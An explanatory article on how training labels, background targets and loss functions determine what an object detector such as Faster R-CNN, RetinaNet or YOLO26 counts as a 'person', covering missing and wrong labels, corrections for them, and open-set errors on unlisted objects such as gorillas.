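# How training labels determine what an object detector counts as a person

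## How an object detector learns what counts as a person

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds and names the objects in an image. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Robots, security cameras and cars with driver assistance depend on these models, and for many of them "person" is the most important class.

Object detectors sometimes make errors that baffle human viewers, such as labeling a gorilla "person" or drawing a box around an upside-down hand and labeling it as something that isn't in the picture. The image may be dark or blurred, or the network may be too small for the task. The error may also come from the training labels, which depend on what objects the training images contained, which of those objects people drew boxes around, and what names they chose.

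An image classifier makes one prediction for a whole image and draws no boxes, while an object detector has to locate and label several objects. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) draws this contrast and defines a detector as a function that maps an image to a set of pairs, each made up of a box and a label from a fixed list. The set should be empty when the image contains nothing on the list. If gorillas aren't on the list, a detector that draws a "person" box around one makes two errors. It reports a listed object where there is none, and it chooses "person" from the available labels.

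### One image through training

Suppose a training photograph shows a zoo visitor and a gorilla behind glass. The annotator's list of labels included "person" but nothing for apes, so the annotator drew a box around only the visitor.

The detector starts from a large number of candidate regions. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) places nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes at each point of a grid. With about 2,400 points, this makes more than 21,000 candidates for one image. One network selects the candidates likely to contain an object, and a second network classifies them.

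Training then compares each candidate with the boxes the annotator drew, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the visitor's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, an area of 20,000 pixels. A candidate of the same size 25 pixels to the right shares 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels with it. Together the two boxes cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000 pixels, so the IoU is 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. If the candidate is 50 pixels to the right instead, the IoU drops to 10,000 / 30,000, or about 0.33.

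Whether 0.6 is enough depends on the designer's thresholds. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) set the thresholds for the network that Faster R-CNN uses as its second stage. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) uses slightly different values for its detector, RetinaNet.

| Detector | Counts as the object | Counts as background | Left out | Candidate at 0.6 | Candidate at 0.33 |
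|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, first stage | above 0.7 | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | left out | left out |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.5 or more | 0.1 to 0.5 | below 0.1 | person | background |
| RetinaNet | 0.5 or more | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | person | background |

(The first stage of Faster R-CNN makes one exception: the candidate that fits a labelled box best counts as the object even if its overlap is below 0.7.)

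A matched candidate receives the class of the labelled object as its target, the answer that training pushes the network towards. Candidates with too little overlap receive the target "background". Under RetinaNet's rule, this includes any candidate that fits the gorilla, unless it also covers most of the visitor. The procedure checks only whether a labelled box is there, not what the region shows. This is why training treats unlabelled objects as background, as Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) point out in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*.

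The next step is the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target. For each candidate, Fast R-CNN outputs one probability per class and one more for background, and these add up to 1. If *u* is the target and *p*ᵤ the probability that the network gave it, the classification loss is

L = −log *p*ᵤ

A candidate on the visitor has a loss of 0.11 if the network gives "person" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. If the network outputs 0.7 for "person" and 0.2 for background on a candidate on the gorilla, the loss is −log 0.2, about 1.6, because the target is background. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that similar regions score higher as background and lower as "person". For matched candidates, the loss has a second term for the distance between the predicted box and the annotator's box. Background candidates have no annotator's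 box to compare against, so their loss has only the first term.

For a new image, which has no labels, the network computes the same probabilities for every candidate, and Girshick uses the probability of a class directly as its confidence score. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression deletes boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring box of the same class, and a threshold then removes low-scoring boxes. A high score for "person" means that, out of the listed classes and background, the region looks most like the regions labeled "person" in training. The outputs include no probability for "gorilla", so all the probability for the gorilla's region is divided among background and the listed classes.

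### The class list

The most widely used class list comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset whose standard training set has 118,287 images. Ultralytics' *COCO Dataset*, the current COCO documentation for the YOLO family of detectors, gives all 80 classes, from "person" at number 0 to "toothbrush" at number 79. Ten are living animals: bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. The list doesn't include apes or monkeys. It also doesn't include hands, arms or faces, so a detector that uses it has no separate names for body parts.

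The label files used in training identify each object by a class number and box coordinates, not by the word "person". The software looks up the name for class 0 in a settings file when it displays a result, so changing that entry to "primate" would change the displayed name without changing the network's weights. The network learns from examples, without a rule that a person is human, is alive, or has a head and two arms. Training adjusts the weights to separate the many image regions labeled 0 from the far larger number without that label, as well as it can. The detector therefore counts as a person whatever the annotators boxed under that number, plus anything the network treats as similar enough. It is hard to predict from the labels alone how much else that will include.

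What counts as background also depends on the list of classes. Ultralytics' software lets a user train on a selection of the COCO classes, and its documentation uses cell phones as an example. Only 4,803 of the training images contain one. The other 113,484 stay in the training set without their labels and, as Ultralytics notes, are used as background images. A photo of a street full of pedestrians, with no cell phone in it, is then an example of an image with nothing to detect.

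A detector's network may, however, have trained on other data before it learned the classes on its list. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained their models for 150 epochs (passes through the data) on another dataset, Objects365, before training them on COCO. Girshick started Fast R-CNN from a network that had learned to sort whole images into 1,000 classes, and replaced its final layer with one for the detector's own classes. Earlier training can affect the features that a network computes, but the detector can output only the names on its final class list, which for YOLO26 is COCO's.

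### How detector families treat background

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, and it separates objects from background in both stages. The first stage gives each candidate an "objectness" score, which Ren and colleagues define as measuring whether the candidate belongs to one of the listed classes or to background, rather than whether any object at all is present. By that definition, the gorilla in the zoo photograph is already background in the first stage. The second stage then chooses among the listed classes and background, which it treats as one more class.

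One-stage detectors skip the selection and score all candidates at once. RetinaNet covers an image with about 100,000 candidates and gives each one a separate score between 0 and 1 for every class. It has no output for background. Instead, the training target for a background candidate is zero for every class, so the network learns to give background regions low scores for all classes.

Since nearly all candidates are background, their many small losses can swamp the few from real objects. Lin and colleagues put the imbalance at around 1 to 1,000 and answered it with the focal loss,

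FL = −(1 − *p*ₜ)^γ log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for them, a candidate with *p*ₜ = 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while one with *p*ₜ = 0.1 keeps 81% of it. Patches of sky soon stop mattering. A background region that scores 0.9 for "person" still counts almost in full, so the examples that resemble people do most of the work of drawing the boundary around the class.

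YOLO26, a current one-stage family, uses fewer candidates. For an image 640 pixels square, its grids have steps of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, which gives 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 candidates. It also uses a different matching rule, under which a candidate can be matched to an object if its centre lies inside the object's labelled box. In the branch of the network that trains on several matches per object, at most ten of these candidates receive the object's class. COCO images contain seven labelled objects on average, so on average fewer than one candidate in a hundred has a target other than background. Previously, a distant pedestrian's box could be too small to contain any candidate's centre, and its label then contributed nothing to training. Jocher and colleagues fixed this by treating any box side under 8 pixels as 16 pixels long during the search for candidates.

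Transformer detectors do away with the grid. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which outputs a fixed number of predictions, well above the number of objects in a typical image. An algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match in class and box position. The remaining predictions receive the target "no object", a class that the paper compares to background in other detectors. Training divides the weight of this class by ten to keep it from dominating. YOLO26 has a second branch that adopts one-to-one matching, but according to Ultralytics' current documentation, the default is the branch that matches several predictions to each object, followed by non-maximum suppression.

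In all these designs, the detector also learns from the absence of a label. The designs differ in how many unlabelled regions they use in training and how much weight they give each one.

Open-vocabulary detectors let users change the class list without retraining. YOLOE-26, the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26, accepts class names as text, so a user can add "gorilla" next to "person". A text encoder turns each name into a vector, the detector computes a vector for each candidate, and the confidence score rises with the match between the two. The detector still has to learn what a gorilla looks like from examples, which for YOLOE-26 come from Objects365 and from images with boxes tied to phrases. It may not have learned what every name a user types refers to.

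### Counting errors

Researchers evaluate a detector by running it on labelled test images. A detection that matches a labelled object of the same class is a true positive. A detection that matches no such object is a false positive, and a labelled object without a matching detection is a false negative. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Researchers do not use true negatives, because they cannot count all the boxes that a detector correctly did not draw.

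In a small example, a test set has four labelled people, and a detector outputs five "person" boxes for it. The last two columns give precision and recall when the threshold is just below each row's score.

| Confidence score | What the box covers | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | a person | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | a person | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
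| 0.85 | a gorilla | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | a person | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | a coat on a hook | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.25, all five boxes remain. Three are true positives, and two, the coat and the gorilla, are false positives. The fourth person has no box and counts as a false negative. A threshold of 0.5 removes the coat but keeps the gorilla. Removing the gorilla requires a threshold above 0.85, which also removes a correct detection of a person.

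Average precision (AP) condenses the table into one number. Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics* describes the usual method, which takes the highest precision reached at or beyond each of 101 recall levels, from 0.00 to 1.00, and averages the results. Here that precision is 1.00 for the 51 levels up to 0.50, 0.75 for the next 25, and zero for the 25 that the detector never reaches, so AP is 69.75 / 101, or 0.69. Removing the gorilla detection would raise AP to 0.75, but removing the coat detection would leave it at 0.69, because a false positive lowers AP only if it scores higher than some true detection. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) links this property to errors that high AP scores conceal.

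AP50 counts a detection as a match if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the candidate with an IoU of 0.6 would pass. The stricter mAP50-95 averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and over all classes. Small differences between published values call for some caution. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) points out that two models are comparable only on the same images with the same settings. For YOLO26n, the smallest YOLO26 model, Ultralytics' own calculation and the COCO-style one differ by about half a point.

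The choice of threshold makes a much larger difference. Ultralytics ran YOLO26n on COCO and kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, the default for measuring AP. Precision over all classes was 0.039, or about one correct box in 26. At 0.25, the threshold that Ultralytics' course page *reading detection metrics* gives for ordinary prediction, precision was 0.733. Raising the threshold also lowered mAP50-95 from 0.402 to 0.336, because it removed correct boxes with low scores. A published AP thus describes a detector at a far lower threshold than most people will use.

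## Absent, unlabelled and mislabelled objects in the training set

The explanation "the gorilla was not labelled" can describe several different training sets. The images may contain no gorillas, or they may contain gorillas that the annotators left without a box, like the one in the zoo photograph. Annotators may also have mislabelled gorillas by boxing them as "person". They can also mark an area as an ignored region, which the training software leaves out of the loss.

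| Training images | Target for the gorilla's region | Direct effect on its "person" score |
|---|---|---|
| No gorillas | none | none |
| Gorillas without boxes | background | lowers it |
| Gorillas boxed as "person" | person | raises it |
| Gorillas inside ignored regions | none | none |

COCO probably contains a few gorillas without boxes. Ultralytics' *LVIS Dataset* describes a dataset that labels COCO's photographs using a much longer list of 1,203 classes, the rarest of which have one to ten training images each. The copy of that list in the documentation of MMDetection, an object detection library, includes "gorilla", which COCO's own list lacks.

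### The score with the lowest loss

RetinaNet gives each class a separate score, so the "person" score has a loss of its own. Suppose that *n* training regions look so alike that the network gives them all the same "person" score *s*. Annotators boxed *k* of them as "person", and the other *n* − *k* count as background. Binary cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no target, adds −ln *s* for each region with the target "person" and −ln(1 − *s*) for each background region:

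L(*s*) = −[*k* ln *s* + (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *s*)]

The slope of this loss is −*k*/*s* + (*n* − *k*)/(1 − *s*). It is zero when *k*(1 − *s*) = (*n* − *k*)*s*, which gives *s* = *k*/*n*. The slope is negative below that value and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the score equals *k*/*n*, the share of similar regions that annotators boxed as "person".

If annotators box 30 of 100 gorilla regions as "person" and leave the other 70 unboxed, the loss is 76.5 at a score of *s* = 0.1, 61.1 at *s* = 0.3 and 69.3 at *s* = 0.5. Each region pushes the network's raw output in proportion to the gap between its score and its target. At *s* = 0.3, the 30 boxed regions push up by 0.7 each and the 70 unboxed regions push down by 0.3 each, so the two groups balance with a total of 21 in each direction.

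If annotators boxed none of the 100 gorillas, *k* is 0 and the loss becomes −100 ln(1 − *s*), which falls from 35.7 at *s* = 0.3 to 1.0 at *s* = 0.01 and keeps falling as the score approaches zero. Unlabelled gorillas therefore work as negative examples, even if nobody intended them to. If annotators boxed all 100 as "person", the loss is −100 ln *s* and the best score is 1, so a detector that then reports a new gorilla as a person is reproducing its labels accurately.

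If the images contain no gorillas, *n* is 0 and the loss is zero for every value of *s*, so the labels don't constrain the score. The same is true if all the gorillas are in ignored regions, because the software removes those regions from the sum. In both cases, a new gorilla's score depends on how the network generalises from other regions. Boxed people raise the score to the extent that a gorilla resembles them, and dogs, bears and tree trunks lower it in the same way.

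### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that training can set *s* for the gorilla regions alone. A real network computes the scores of all regions with the same weights, so every boxed person also affects the score of anything that looks like a person.

Yang, Liang and Carin (2020), in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*, observed this effect in Faster R-CNN. They randomly removed 10% of the boxes from Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. In every epoch, they checked whether the network detected the objects that had lost their boxes just before and just after it trained on their image. Detections of these objects dropped after each such step, as expected when the training target is background. Detections then recovered while the network trained on boxed objects of the same classes in other images. Over the first five epochs, the detection rate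 for objects without boxes rose but stayed below the rate for objects with boxes.

This result makes sense if unlabelled people belong to the same group of similar regions as labelled people, since about 90% of that group have boxes. A gorilla's group is less clear. If the network's features separate gorillas from people, 100 unlabelled gorillas form their own group with *k*/*n* = 0. If the features don't separate them, the gorillas join, for example, 10,000 boxed people, and *k*/*n* is 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. A handful of unlabelled gorillas in COCO might therefore have little effect.

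Region sampling also changes the best score, because Faster R-CNN trains on only some of its candidate regions. If the sample included all 30 boxed gorilla regions from the example but only 7 of the 70 others, the best score would be 30/37, or 0.81. The focal loss changes the best score too. With γ = 2 and no other weighting, 30 boxed regions in 100 give a best score of about 0.42 instead of 0.30. The ratio *k*/*n* therefore reliably indicates whether labels raise or lower a score, but it predicts the exact score poorly.

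### Ignored regions

Pedestrian datasets use ignored regions for areas that annotators cannot label with confidence. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) has 13,172 of them in 5,000 street images, alongside boxes for 35,016 people. Some cover crowds in which annotators could not tell individuals apart, or places where they were unsure whether a person was present. Annotators also searched each image for human figures that are not real people, such as posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and marked those as ignored too.

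The standard Faster R-CNN software did not treat such regions specially, and training on them as background made the detector worse. On the Caltech pedestrian dataset, excluding them from the training sample lowered the miss rate from 12.70% to 11.37%. The miss rate is the share of people a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false positives per image.

When a dataset marks mannequins and posters as ignored regions, no training example lowers their "person" score. The score then depends on how the detector generalises from other examples, and a mannequin's shape is very close to a person's. The benchmark also disregards detections that match an ignored region, so a detector could box every mannequin in the test images without changing its published result.

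### People without boxes

The same arithmetic applies when annotators miss an object that is on the class list. If they boxed 70 of 100 similar pedestrians, the best score for each of the 100 is 0.7. That is lower than it should be, but still far above the scores for sky and asphalt. AP depends on the order of the scores, so it should fall only a little, but a fixed threshold may remove many correct detections.

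Wu and colleagues, who proposed soft sampling, deleted boxes from Pascal VOC and trained Faster R-CNN on the rest. With all boxes in place, AP50 averaged over the classes was 81.28 out of 100. It fell to 76.75 with 30% of the boxes missing, 74.62 with 40% and 69.11 with 50%. The confidence scores fell much more clearly than AP50, but their order changed little. Wu and colleagues therefore advise choosing a separate threshold for each class when using detectors trained with missing boxes.

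They also trained a detector that left objects with deleted boxes out of the loss, instead of treating them as background. AP50 was then 79.26 with 30% of the boxes missing and 74.54 with 50% missing. The comparison shows that, at 30%, having fewer examples lowered AP50 by 2.0 points and training on real objects as background lowered it by another 2.5. At 50%, the drops were 6.7 and 5.4 points.

*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection with Sparsely Annotated Label* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of missing labels on the detection of people alone. The study used KAIST, a dataset of paired ordinary and thermal images, and deleted small boxes more often than large ones, since human annotators tend to miss small or partly hidden pedestrians. The miss rate of a one-stage detector rose from 7.58% with all the boxes to 13.89% with 30% of them deleted, 19.27% with 50% and 31.87%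 with 70%. This rise is hard to compare with the fall in AP50 on Pascal VOC, which looks less severe, because the miss rate covers only settings with few false positives and the deletions fell mainly on people who are hard to detect anyway.

### Three early corrections

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several ways to weaken the false background signal. Soft sampling reduces the weight of background candidates that are far from any labelled box. It first computes each candidate's overlap *o*, measured as IoU, with the labelled boxes. It then multiplies the candidate's gradient, the signal that adjusts the network's weights, by

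G(*o*) = 0.25 + 0.75 exp(−50 exp(−20*o*))

A background candidate that overlaps a labelled pedestrian by 0.3 keeps 91% of its weight in the training loss. At 0.2 it keeps 55%, and with no overlap it keeps 25%. The reasoning is that a candidate that partly covers a labelled person is unlikely to contain a second, unlabelled object, whereas a candidate elsewhere in the image might. For candidates with no overlap, the lower weight reduces the harm from an unlabelled pedestrian to a quarter, but it reduces the useful signal from empty road by the same proportion.

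With 30% of the boxes missing, soft sampling raised AP50 from 76.75 to 78.24. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that discards every background candidate with little or no overlap with a labelled box. With the same share of boxes missing, this rule gave 74.68, worse than no correction, because the detector needs ordinary background to learn from. On 50 classes from Open Images, a large dataset in which many objects already lack boxes, soft sampling raised AP50 from 42.57 to 45.92.

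Background recalibration loss goes further and can reverse the training signal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, designed it for RetinaNet. It applies to candidates whose overlap with every labelled box is below 0.1. Let *b* be the probability the network gives to the target "background". If *b* is above 0.5, the ordinary focal loss applies. Otherwise the loss becomes

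−*b*^γ log(1 − *b*)

apart from a constant weight. This expression is lowest at *b* = 0, so the candidate trains as if it had an object's label. For a forgotten pedestrian with a "person" score of 0.7, *b* is 0.3. With γ = 2 the ordinary loss is 0.59 and pushes the score down. The recalibrated loss is 0.03 and pushes it gently up.

The reversal accounts for a small part of the improvement. In the hardest test, with 65% of the Pascal VOC boxes missing, it raised AP50 from 59.8 to 60.8 when the affected candidates kept their full weight. Reducing their weight to a tenth raised AP50 to 66.1. On COCO with half the boxes missing, the method raised AP over all IoU thresholds from 23.7 to 32.7. With complete labels, it lowered AP50 by 1.5 points on Pascal VOC and AP by 0.7 points on COCO.

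Positive-unlabelled training, which Yang and colleagues applied to the first stage of Faster R-CNN, changes the assumption behind the loss. A region with a box is a positive example, but a region without one is merely unlabelled and may contain an object. Let π be the true share of objects among the regions. The average background loss over all regions is then a mixture: π times the average for objects, plus 1 − π times the average for true background. Only the second part should count. Boxed objects provide an estimate of the first part, so the method subtracts it:

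R = π R⁺(boxed) + max{0, R⁻(unlabelled) − π R⁻(boxed)}

Here R⁺ is the average loss with "object" as the target, and R⁻ is the average loss with "background". The maximum prevents the estimated background loss from becoming negative. If all regions have the same score *s*, the formula reduces to −π ln *s* − (1 − π) ln(1 − *s*), which is lowest at *s* = π. The best score is now the true share of objects instead of the share with boxes.

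Nobody knows π in advance, so the method estimates it during training from the share of sampled candidates that the network scores at 0.5 or more. The derivation assumes that boxed objects are typical of all objects, which is doubtful if annotators mostly miss small and hidden ones.

Yang and colleagues removed various shares of the boxes from Pascal VOC and COCO, and their positive-unlabelled training method improved AP50 across a wide range of those shares. With no boxes removed, it gained 0.2 points on Pascal VOC and 0.3 on COCO. The gain was larger on Visual Genome, whose annotators worked with a huge vocabulary and left many objects without boxes. Yang and colleagues also found that, for the same total number of boxes, a smaller set of completely labelled images gave better detectors than a larger set of partly labelled ones, even with positive-unlabelled training.

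| Correction | Detector | Dataset | Boxes removed | AP50 before | AP50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft sampling | Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 30% | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| Soft sampling | Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 50% | 69.1 | 73.5 |
| Background recalibration | RetinaNet | Pascal VOC | 21% | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| Background recalibration | RetinaNet | Pascal VOC | 39% | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| Background recalibration | RetinaNet | Pascal VOC | 65% | 59.8 | 66.2 |
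| Background recalibration | RetinaNet | COCO | 50% | 40.6 | 50.8 |
| Positive-unlabelled | Faster R-CNN | Visual Genome | none | 17.4 | 19.9 |

These corrections could make a detector more likely to count a gorilla as a person, because none of them can distinguish a person the annotators missed from an unlabelled gorilla that looks like one. Training normally lowers the unlabelled gorilla's "person" score. Soft sampling weakens that effect to a quarter of its usual strength, and background recalibration raises the score instead once it passes 0.5. The AP figures in the table cover only listed classes, so they do not measure how often this happens.

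### One-stage and two-stage detectors

Missing boxes tend to harm one-stage detectors more than two-stage ones. In their recalibration experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, with a version of Faster R-CNN, which has two stages. With all boxes present, RetinaNet scored 76.8 and Faster R-CNN 77.8. With 39% of the boxes missing, RetinaNet fell to 67.4 and Faster R-CNN only to 71.7. But with 65% missing, both scored just under 60.

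The difference comes from how each detector selects background examples. The first stage of Faster R-CNN draws a small random sample from a very large number of candidates, so it rarely includes one that matches an unlabelled object. RetinaNet trains on every candidate, including all those that match unlabelled objects, and the focal loss barely reduces the weight of an unlabelled pedestrian with a high "person" score.

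Wu and colleagues trained the first stage of Faster R-CNN with 30% of the boxes missing and the second stage with all of them, and the detector's performance did not change. Missing boxes affect the second stage more, because it receives a few hundred candidates that the first stage selected as likely objects. *S²Teacher* (2025) gives the same explanation for aerial images, where small objects are close together, and reduces the effect by lowering the loss on objects that were probably left unlabelled.

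Two-stage detectors do not handle every kind of bad label better than one-stage detectors. Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, added four kinds of error to COCO's training labels at once: missing boxes, wrong class names, shifted boxes and invented boxes. With each error at a rate of 20%, the two-stage Faster R-CNN dropped from 37.4 AP to 26.6 and the one-stage RetinaNet from 36.5 to 27.6. They suggest that a two-stage detector is more sensitive because its first stage also learns from the faulty labels. DINO, a later transformer detector, dropped from 49.0 to 36.5 but remained the most accurate model they tested.

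### Filling in the missing boxes

*MonoSAOD* (2026) describes in its survey of the field how research has since moved from reducing the weight of unlabelled regions to finding the objects in them. *SPWOOD* (2026) still uses the older approach, multiplying the focal loss by an extra factor when a region treated as background has a high object score. Most newer methods also generate pseudo-labels, which are boxes that a model proposes and that are then used in training as if an annotator had drawn them.

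Lee and colleagues use two copies of a pedestrian detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher proposes boxes for people the annotators may have missed. The method compares the features inside each proposed box with those of labelled pedestrians and gives more weight to the kinds of image, ordinary or thermal, in which these features match well. It also pastes labelled pedestrians into other training images with similar brightness. Proposed boxes that pass a strict test become labels for the rest of training. With 30% of the KAIST boxes missing, the method reduced the miss rate from 13.89% to 8.56%, compared with 11.90% for background recalibration.

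Pseudo-labels can also introduce errors. With the full set of KAIST labels, Calibrated Teacher, an earlier pseudo-label method, raised the miss rate from 7.58% to 9.87%. The method of Lee and colleagues lowered it to 6.50%, perhaps because even the full set lacks some boxes.

For listed classes, missing manual labels reduced a detector's accuracy only slightly in at least one setting. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (Klees, Heller and Rottmann, 2026) starts with boxes proposed by Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector. A human annotator inspects a small share of the boxes and gives each one a class or marks it as background. The method links boxes with similar features and spreads the annotator's answers along the links, giving every box a probability for each class and for background. A detector trained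 on the resulting COCO labels reached 40.5 AP at 1% of the labelling cost, compared with 40.9 AP with the full manual labels.

An annotator's "background" answers could help with gorillas, because rejecting a few "person" boxes on gorillas lowers the probability of "person" for similar boxes throughout the dataset. If the annotator inspects no gorillas, the closest answers may be for boxes on people.

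*Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (Han, Kim and Park, 2026) addresses the confusion between forgotten objects and unknown ones. Its detector has to find objects of the listed classes and report objects outside the list as "unknown", although both kinds can appear in training images without a box. The method generates pseudo-labels for the listed classes. To find unknown objects, it compares the class outputs for the same region in two altered versions of an image. If the region looks like an object but the outputs disagree, the method labels it "unknown" for training.

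In the first test, the 20 Pascal VOC classes were listed and the other 60 COCO classes were unknown. With complete labels, CROWD, an existing detector for this task, scored 61.7 AP on the listed classes and found 57.9% of the unknown objects. With about 66% of the boxes missing, it scored 34.4 AP and found 40.7%. The new method recovered part of the loss, reaching 45.4 AP and 45.6%, but it processes only 2.5 images per second, which is too slow for most cameras and vehicles.

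### Wrong names compared with missing boxes

Ryoo and colleagues also added each kind of error to COCO separately and trained Faster R-CNN on the altered labels. Without added errors, the detector scored 37.4 AP.

| Error added to the labels | AP at 5% | AP at 10% | AP at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class name | 36.5 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| Shifted box | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Missing box | 37.1 | 36.8 | 36.1 |
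| Invented box | 37.1 | 36.9 | 36.5 |
| All four together | 35.7 | 33.1 | 26.6 |

At a 20% error rate, wrong names lowered the score by 2.4 points and missing boxes lowered it by 1.3. A wrong name removes a correct example from one class and adds a false one to another. A missing box also removes a correct example, but the false background example it creates is mixed in with an enormous number of true ones. Combining all four types of error at the same rate lowered the score by 10.8 points, more than the 6.6-point sum of their separate effects.

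Other experiments show the same order, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports that AP fell by less than 2 points with 60% of the labels missing, and that wrong names and inaccurate boxes did much more harm. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) reports that deleting half the boxes in KITTI, a driving dataset, reduced performance from 0.629 to 0.518.

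Wrong class labels did far more damage on KITTI when labels were scarce. *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) used only 10% of the dataset's labels and assigned random classes to 20% of the objects. AP fell from 47.16 to 35.91. Correcting the classes with predictions that stayed the same when the image was altered raised the share of correct classes from 86.83% to 95.70% and AP to 42.55.

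In the widely used datasets that Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, wrong class labels are much rarer than missing boxes. Missing boxes may therefore do more harm in total, even if each one does less harm than a wrong label.

These experiments are a weak guide to gorillas labelled "person", because the wrong labels in the COCO and KITTI tests were random. If 20% of people receive a random other label from COCO's list, the "person" score that best fits the labels is still 0.8 for a person, compared with about 0.0025 for each of the 79 other classes. Ryoo and colleagues chose random labels so that their test would work on any dataset, and they note that research on image classifiers also simulates confusions between similar classes, such as dogs and cats.

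Annotators who consistently box gorillas as "person" produce an error of that second kind. The wrong labels are then all the same class, and *k*/*n* for gorillas is 1. There may be only a few dozen such boxes among hundreds of thousands of correct ones, too few to visibly change AP on a test set with hardly any gorillas.

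## Detections of objects that are not on the class list

When no gorilla appears in the training images, the labels don't determine what "person" score a gorilla gets, and the detector has to generalise from other objects. The same is true of most things a camera can photograph, since even 80 classes cover only a small part of them. An ordinary detector should ignore these unknown objects, but it often labels them as the closest class on its list, sometimes with a score above 0.9.

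### What the confidence score compares

A detector's last layer computes one raw number for each class, called a logit. Faster R-CNN converts the logits *z* into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose that a detector has only three outputs, "person", "bear" and background, and that the region around a gorilla produces logits of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, giving 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum, 64.7, so the probability of "person" is 0.84. Logits of 1, −1 and −2 give the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A region with weak responses for every class can therefore score as high as one with a strong response for "person", and the score does not measure how close the region is to any training example.

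RetinaNet scores each class separately, so it could in principle give a gorilla low scores for everything. Its "person" score is

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), with *z* = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of features that the network computed for the region, and *w* and *b* are learned weights. The score is 0.5 where *z* is zero and keeps rising on one side of that boundary, however unusual the features become. If *b* is zero and typical boxed people have *z* = 3, they score 0.95. An unfamiliar object with the same features at double the strength has *z* = 6 and scores 0.998.

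A detector is supposed to classify regions containing unlisted objects as background, but Faster R-CNN can report a class even when background has a higher probability. The software compares each class probability with the threshold separately, so a region with 0.4 for "person" and 0.6 for background still gets a "person" box at a threshold of 0.25. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) explains that detectors work this way because the background probability can exceed that of the correct class even on listed objects. Wu and colleagues, in the 2025 study that contrasts detectors with image classifiers, tried discarding every region for which background had the highest probability. Accuracy on listed classes fell by only about 1%, so this rule seems to remove few correct detections.

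### Open-set detection

Open-set detection is the task of finding listed objects in images that also contain unknown ones, without labeling the unknown ones as listed classes. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) described how a network trained on a fixed list has to choose a known class and often does so with high confidence. Dhamija and colleagues later formalized the problem and defined a test for it. Their opening example uses detectors trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, which do not include elephants. When shown elephants, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with 0.96 confidence and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77.

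They argue that detecting an object that is not on the class list is a different kind of error from missing one that is. If a detector misses a person, the training or the dataset may be at fault. But no dataset can include examples of every object that a detector should reject, so it is unrealistic to expect the detector to reject them all. A background class helps the detector reject some unknown objects but doesn't guarantee that it will reject the rest.

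A detector's design affects how it errs on unlisted objects. Early detectors such as OverFeat had no background class, so every image region had to match a listed class, and false detections were common. RetinaNet scores each class separately, so it has the problem described above, in which a region can be arbitrarily far from the training examples and still receive the class. Dhamija and colleagues call this unbounded open space risk. The early YOLO models first computed an "objectness" score, which their designers meant as the probability that a region contains a listed object. In tests, the score was also high for many unknown objects, so it is closer to a measure of whether any object is present.

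### Unlabelled and unseen objects

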